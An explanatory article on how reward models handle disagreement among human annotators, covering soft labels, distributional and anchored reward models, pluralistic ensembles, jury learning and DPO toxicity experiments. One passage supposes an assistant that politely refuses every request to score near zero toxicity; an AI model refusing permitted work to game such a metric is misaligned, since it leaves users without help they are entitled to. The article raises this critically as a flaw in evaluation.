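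Better probabilities don't necessarily help identify the items people disagree on. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) trained classifiers on soft labels for sexism in Arabic comments. Their AUROC for finding disputed comments was only 0.01 to 0.08 higher than that of a simple word-frequency model. Asking language models to predict the vote count didn't help either.

For datasets with only one label per pair, Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Binary*, had Llama 3 70B judge each training pair ten times, and used its votes to set a margin:

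margin = |votes for A − 5| / 5

loss = −ln σ(score of chosen response − score of rejected response − margin)

Here σ is the Bradley-Terry curve. An 8–2 vote gives a margin of 0.6, and a 5–5 vote gives zero. The margin pushes the scores further apart when most of the simulated votes agree, but leaves the ordinary loss unchanged when they split evenly.

Three annotators estimated how many people out of ten would choose each response in 150 pairs. On the 106 pairs whose prompts had several correct answers, the reward model's correlation with these estimates rose from 0.572 to 0.626. It stayed at about 0.80 on the other 44. The gain and the test are both small, and ten answers from one model mainly show how unsure that model is.

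### A range of scores for each response

Distributional reward models are designed to distinguish divided opinion from indifference by predicting a range of scores for each response. Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed two versions in 2023.

The mean-and-variance version predicts an average score μ and a standard deviation s for each response. If an annotator prefers A to B, the loss is

loss = −ln Φ((μA − μB) / √(sA² + sB²))

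where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. Suppose A's average is 1 point higher than B's. If both standard deviations are 0.5, the model predicts that 92% of people prefer A. If both are 2, it predicts 64%.

The categorical version gives each response a probability for every score on a fixed scale:

P(A preferred to B) = sum over all pairs of scores of P(A gets i) × P(B gets j) × w

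where w is 1 if i is higher than j, 0 if it is lower and ½ if they are equal. This version can represent a response that half of people love and half hate.

Suppose half of people give response A a score of 1 and the other half give it 5, while everyone gives response B a 3. Against a response that always gets 3, A and B both win half the time, counting ties as half a win. But against a response that always gets 4, A still wins half the time and B never wins. To learn that A is divisive, the model therefore needs comparisons with responses of varying quality.

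### Reading the scores cautiously

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested both versions on Anthropic's combined helpfulness and harmlessness labels, where the hidden context is whether each annotator was judging helpfulness or harmlessness. They then gave the reward models pairs of responses to jailbreak prompts, which try to trick an assistant into harmful behaviour. Each pair had one safe response and one harmful one.

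| Reward model | Harmful response ranked higher | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, helpfulness labels only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard, harmlessness labels only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard, both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean-and-variance, average score | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean-and-variance, cautious score | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical, average score | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical, cautious score | 13.4% | 66.2% |

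The cautious score is the 0.01-quantile, the value that the response's score should exceed 99% of the time. If the scores follow a bell curve, it is the average minus 2.33 standard deviations. Suppose a helpful but harmful answer has an average of 2 and a standard deviation of 1.5, while a refusal has an average of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.3. The refusal has the higher cautious score, about 0.3 compared with −1.5, even though its average is lower.

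Predicting a distribution improved safety only when the researchers penalised responses with uncertain scores. With average scores alone, both distributional models ranked the harmful response higher more often than the standard model did. The researchers tested only rankings and didn't train an assistant with these scores. The percentages are all consistent with a test of 187 pairs, so the drop from 25.1% to 13.4% would be from 47 pairs to 25.

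The distributions did show that the data mixed two goals. The researchers calculated the share of variation in scores that came from differences between responses rather than from the spread within each response's predicted scores. For the mean-and-variance model, this share was 0.89 on helpfulness labels and 0.77 on harmlessness labels, but only 0.53 on the two combined.

Caution can also work against a minority. In the Pell Grant example, most users lose 1 point when the response includes information about the grant. Including it has a cautious score of −1, compared with 0 for omitting it, so the assistant would still leave it out. A low quantile protects people from responses they would dislike, but it does not account for how much others would gain.

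### Using ties and strength

The 2023 loss ignores ties and treats slight and significant preferences alike. Zhang and colleagues built a version that accounts for ties and for the strength of a preference. Their model represents the difference between two scores as a bell curve divided into five regions. A difference between −0.5 and 0.5 is a tie, a difference between 0.5 and 1.5 in either direction is a slight preference, and anything larger is a significant preference. Training matches the area under the curve in each region to the share of annotators who gave that label.

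If the average difference is 0.5 in A's favour, the predicted labels depend heavily on the standard deviation:

| Label | Standard deviation 0.5 | Standard deviation 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| A significantly better | 2% | 25% |
| A slightly better | 48% | 25% |
| Tie | 48% | 25% |
| B slightly better | 2% | 16% |
| B significantly better | 0% | 9% |

Training also allows the two scores to be correlated, because annotators who like one of two similar responses will probably like the other.

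On MultiPref, this model detected diverging preferences with an AUROC of 0.615, compared with 0.458 for the Bradley-Terry model trained on majority labels. Their accuracy was nearly the same, at 66.4% and 66.3% respectively. On HelpSteer2, this model's AUROC was 0.582, which is close to the upper limit of what guessing could produce. A classifier that predicted the distribution of HelpSteer2's 1-to-5 ratings reached 0.648, but its accuracy was about two points lower than the Bradley-Terry model's.

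An AUROC of 0.615 is still weak for practical use. If the detector's scores for diverging and agreed pairs follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold that catches a third of the diverging pairs also flags a fifth of the agreed ones. The detector could help a developer choose which pairs to send to more annotators, but it is too unreliable to decide automatically how an assistant should treat a prompt.

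The 2023 loss reached only 53.3% accuracy on MultiPref in the same test. The loss itself may not be that poor, since a similar model trained on soft labels in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* was about as accurate as Bradley-Terry models.

### Can comparisons reveal the variance?

*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* points out a weakness in earlier mean-and-variance models. Doubling every average and every standard deviation leaves the predicted preferences unchanged, so the labels can't show which values are right.

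This is harmless when ranking responses to one prompt, because doubling everything preserves the order. It matters more when developers compare prompts. Annotators only compare responses to the same prompt, so the scale could differ between prompts, and a larger variance wouldn't prove that a prompt was more divisive. A single pair also supplies only one vote share, from which the model must estimate two averages and two standard deviations. It can do so only by generalising from similar responses.

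The proposed solution adds two yes-or-no labels, called anchors, to individual responses. They record whether the response exceeds a low quality threshold and whether it exceeds a high one. Let z1 and z2 be the bell-curve values for the probabilities of exceeding the low threshold t1 and the high threshold t2. Then

s = (t2 − t1) / (z1 − z2)

μ = t1 + s × z1

Suppose the thresholds are −1 and 1, and a response has an 84% chance of exceeding the first and a 16% chance of exceeding the second. Then z1 = 1 and z2 = −1, so the response's average is 0 and its standard deviation is 1. If the chances are 69% and 31%, the average is still 0 but the standard deviation is 2.

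The anchors improved accuracy on RewardBench considerably, from 71.7% with ordinary soft labels to between 78.4% and 82.1% for the models trained on MultiPref. But on PPE-P, two of the three anchored versions scored 58.2% and 56.3%, below the 59.3% for ordinary soft labels. With the anchored models, picking the response with the best low-quantile score also gave better results according to a separate reward model.

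These results don't show that the variance measures human disagreement. The anchors came from another reward model or from DeepSeek V4 judges, with one fixed pair of labels per response. The model may therefore have learned how predictable an AI judge's score is. Anchors from several human annotators would fit the theory better but cost more.

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) introduces a newer categorical model and argues that distributions with several peaks can capture conflicts between annotators. It reports accuracy gains of 2.9% to 7.4% over earlier reward models, but a model can become more accurate without learning anything about who disagrees or how much.

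### Several reward models from anonymous votes

Developers can also train several reward models, each representing a different view. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) calls such a set pairwise calibrated if the share of models that score one response in a pair higher matches the share of annotators who prefer it. For the necklace pair, three of five equally weighted models would give the higher score to the response that 60% of annotators preferred.

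Finding a perfectly calibrated set of models is computationally intractable in general, but the researchers prove that a small set can come close. In their experiments, the sets matched annotators' vote shares better than the best possible single model that always picks a side. That model is a weak baseline because it predicts a 100% vote share for the side it picks in every pair, while a Bradley-Terry model trained on soft labels can predict 60%.

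The main benefit of having several reward models is that a developer can use each one to train a separate version of the assistant. However, anonymous votes don't show which preferences belong to the same person. Suppose people split evenly between short and long answers, and evenly between formal and casual ones. One model could favor short formal answers and the other long casual ones, or one could favor short casual answers and the other long formal ones. Both pairs of models fit the votes, so a developer could end up with two assistants that each suit a combination of preferences nobody has. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues accept that the true preferences can't be recovered, and aim only to match the votes.

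They also propose removing reward models that disagree with annotators far more often than the best single model does. In crowd B, where 20% of people have exactly the opposite taste, the best model disagrees with 20% of labels and the minority's model with 80%. If the cut-off were three times the best model's rate, or 60%, the developer would remove the minority's model. In crowd A, the same rule would correctly remove a model that had learned only from mistakes.

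### Methods that know who labelled

If developers know which annotator gave each label, they can learn consistent views instead of guessing them from vote shares.

| Method | What it optimises | Main costs |
|---|---|---|
| Annotator-specific model | The accuracy of its predictions for each annotator | Many labels per person; a stored record of each person's opinions |
| Jury learning | The same predictions, which it combines into a chosen jury's verdict | Background data on annotators; someone has to choose the jury |
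| Personalised reward model | The fit between scores and one user's preferences | Data from every user; a risk of echo chambers |
| Max-min objective | The average score of the worst-off group | A lower overall average; results depend on how developers define the groups |

Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2022) described an annotator-specific approach in which annotators share most of a model but each has a separate output. This approach needs many labels from each annotator. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) used a dataset of 20,148 posts with three labels each, but only the 106 annotators with at least 50 training posts got their own output. The model classifies a new post by averaging all 106 predictions, so the result is again a vote share. A threshold of 50 would also leave out many people in Community Alignment, where the median annotator made 67 comparisons.

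Keeping annotators' labels separate may also change less than developers hope. *What Majority Labels Hide* found that training on soft labels or individual annotators' labels affected the model's overall agreement with people less than it affected which comments they agreed on.

Jury learning, which Gordon and colleagues introduced in 2022, requires developers to state whose views count. The developer specifies a jury, and the model predicts how each member would vote. In the lynching-tree example, 70% of Black annotators and 36% of White annotators called the conversation unsafe. At those rates, a jury of three Black and nine White members would cast an average of about 5.3 of its 12 votes for "unsafe". With six of each, the average would be 6.4, a narrow majority. The model can calculate either verdict, but the calculation doesn't establish which jury is right.

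Personalised models don't need a common verdict. They can learn from a user's past choices or from a description of the user, but they have little information about new users. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues warn that these models can create echo chambers. Remembering that a user prefers short answers seems harmless, but following a preference for answers that confirm the user's politics is more troubling, because the assistant may stop mentioning good objections. Using a small number of reward models is partly meant to limit this.

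Max-min methods, such as the MaxMin-RLHF method that Chakraborty and colleagues proposed in 2024, aim to protect groups that an average would neglect. Ignoring the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model, they maximise

the lowest of the groups' average scores

For the three groups who wanted summaries of different lengths, this favours medium summaries, the same compromise that the standard reward model produces.

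Max-min also requires developers to compare how well off different groups are, which preference labels don't show. Suppose information about the Pell Grant moves high-income users from 30 points to 29 and low-income users from 5 to 25. The worst-off group gains 20 points, so under max-min the assistant should mention the grant. If both groups start at zero, the same changes leave high-income users at −1 and low-income users at 20, so under max-min the assistant should not mention it. Each group would make the same choice between the two responses in both cases.

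### Does keeping every rating make a better assistant?

Ali and colleagues tested ways of handling disagreement by fine-tuning seven open models that had 1 to 14 billion parameters and little or no safety filtering. They used DPO and the toxicity ratings from their survey of 1,095 people. GPT-4o-mini then scored the models' answers from 0 (not toxic) to 1 (highly toxic). The table shows the average change from the original models and how many ratings each method keeps.

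| Treatment of disagreement | Ratings kept | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| Keep every rating | 5,475 | −0.242 |
| Average the ratings | 1,761 | −0.229 |
| Majority vote | 1,761 | −0.158 |
| Keep one person's rating | 1,761 | −0.146 |
| Keep only unanimous ratings | About 240 to 275 | −0.039 |

The researchers emphasise that keeping every rating reduced toxicity 53% more than a majority vote did. They don't report how many training comparisons each method produced. The counts for the merged ratings follow from the number of rated responses, which was 1,761. The last count is an estimate based on the share of responses on which people disagreed, which ranged from 84.5% to 86.2% depending on the question.

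Having less data could explain much of the poor result from training only on unanimous ratings, which used about 5% as many ratings as the full dataset. To test this, the researchers would need to train on an equally small random sample of all the ratings.

Data size doesn't explain the whole pattern, though. Averaging did almost as well as using the full dataset, with only a third as many ratings. It also did much better than a majority vote, which left the same number of ratings.

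Averaging merges the ratings into one, so its success isn't evidence for keeping disagreement. It may have worked because it uses every annotator's rating and cancels some of the noise. Majority voting was also at a disadvantage, because each response had only about three ratings on a five-point scale and there was often no majority. If three people answered 1, 2 and 5, the method picked one of these at random, which is the same as keeping one person's rating. That would explain why majority voting and keeping one person's rating had such similar results. This problem wouldn't arise if three annotators each had to choose between two responses, because one response would always have a majority.

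The rating scale had a smaller effect. Five-point ratings reduced toxicity by 0.242, three-point ratings by 0.225 and yes-or-no ratings by 0.198. The yes-or-no version also dropped neutral ratings, so it again had less data.

An assistant can become less toxic without representing its annotators more faithfully. One that politely refused every request could score close to zero for toxicity while representing almost nobody. The comparison used a single AI judge to score toxicity, although people disagreed about what was toxic. Two experts checked 50 responses and agreed with the judge 85% of the time on average, which supports its scores but doesn't show whose view of toxicity they reflect.

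The same problem affects the experiment with different groups of annotators. Models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower on toxicity than those trained on men's. Models trained on White participants' ratings scored 0.046 higher on emotional awareness than those trained on Black participants'. These results suggest that group differences carry over into the models. They don't show that one group gave better feedback, because GPT-4o-mini's scores for emotional awareness may be closer to one group's judgments than the other's. A direct test of representation would have new people from each group judge the trained models.

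### What should the assistant say?

Even with a perfect prediction that 60% of users want the long necklace response and 40% want the short one, the assistant still needs a way to choose which to write.

Always giving the majority answer satisfies 60% of users, more than any other fixed choice between the two. Sampling long answers 60% of the time and short ones 40% of the time sounds fairer, but each user would get the answer they prefer only

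0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52%

of the time. Sampling is more useful when variety itself matters, as in story ideas, or when researchers want a model to imitate a survey.

*Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (Jo, 2026) trained a small Llama model to answer political questions in the same proportions as survey respondents. On unseen questions, the average distance between the model's answers and people's fell from 0.22 to 0.13. Adjusting only the randomness of the original model's answers, with one setting for all questions, reduced it to 0.17. Another version, trained on answers from the game show *Family Feud*, lost some of its creative ability.

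Giving several answers works well when a user may want to see the range of opinion. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues suggest collecting one answer from each version of the assistant, then showing them all or combining them into a consensus statement. For the necklace question, however, showing both a long answer and a short one would still give a long response to users who want a short one.

Asking the user a question is better when the disagreement comes from missing information, as with the request to act as a database server, because one question can replace a guess about what most people mean. It is less useful for small matters of style, where reading and answering the question may take longer than reading a slightly unsuitable reply. If a user is already known to like brief answers, the assistant can tailor its reply without asking.

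A written rule is often easier to defend for refusals, where an answer that one user wants may harm somebody else. Much early preference training followed written rules. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) describes InstructGPT's annotators as extending the judgment of its designers, who wrote the instructions and answered questions about difficult cases in a shared chat room. Applicants for the annotation job were at a disadvantage if they agreed with the designers less than 75% of the time.

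With a rule like this, annotators' votes no longer decide the answer, but designers can still use their disagreements to find where the rule is unclear or unpopular. If annotators split over a video game about overthrowing the government, the designers can decide whether fiction needs an exception and publish their reasons. People can then object to the rule itself, which they can't do when a majority vote in the training data has settled the question.
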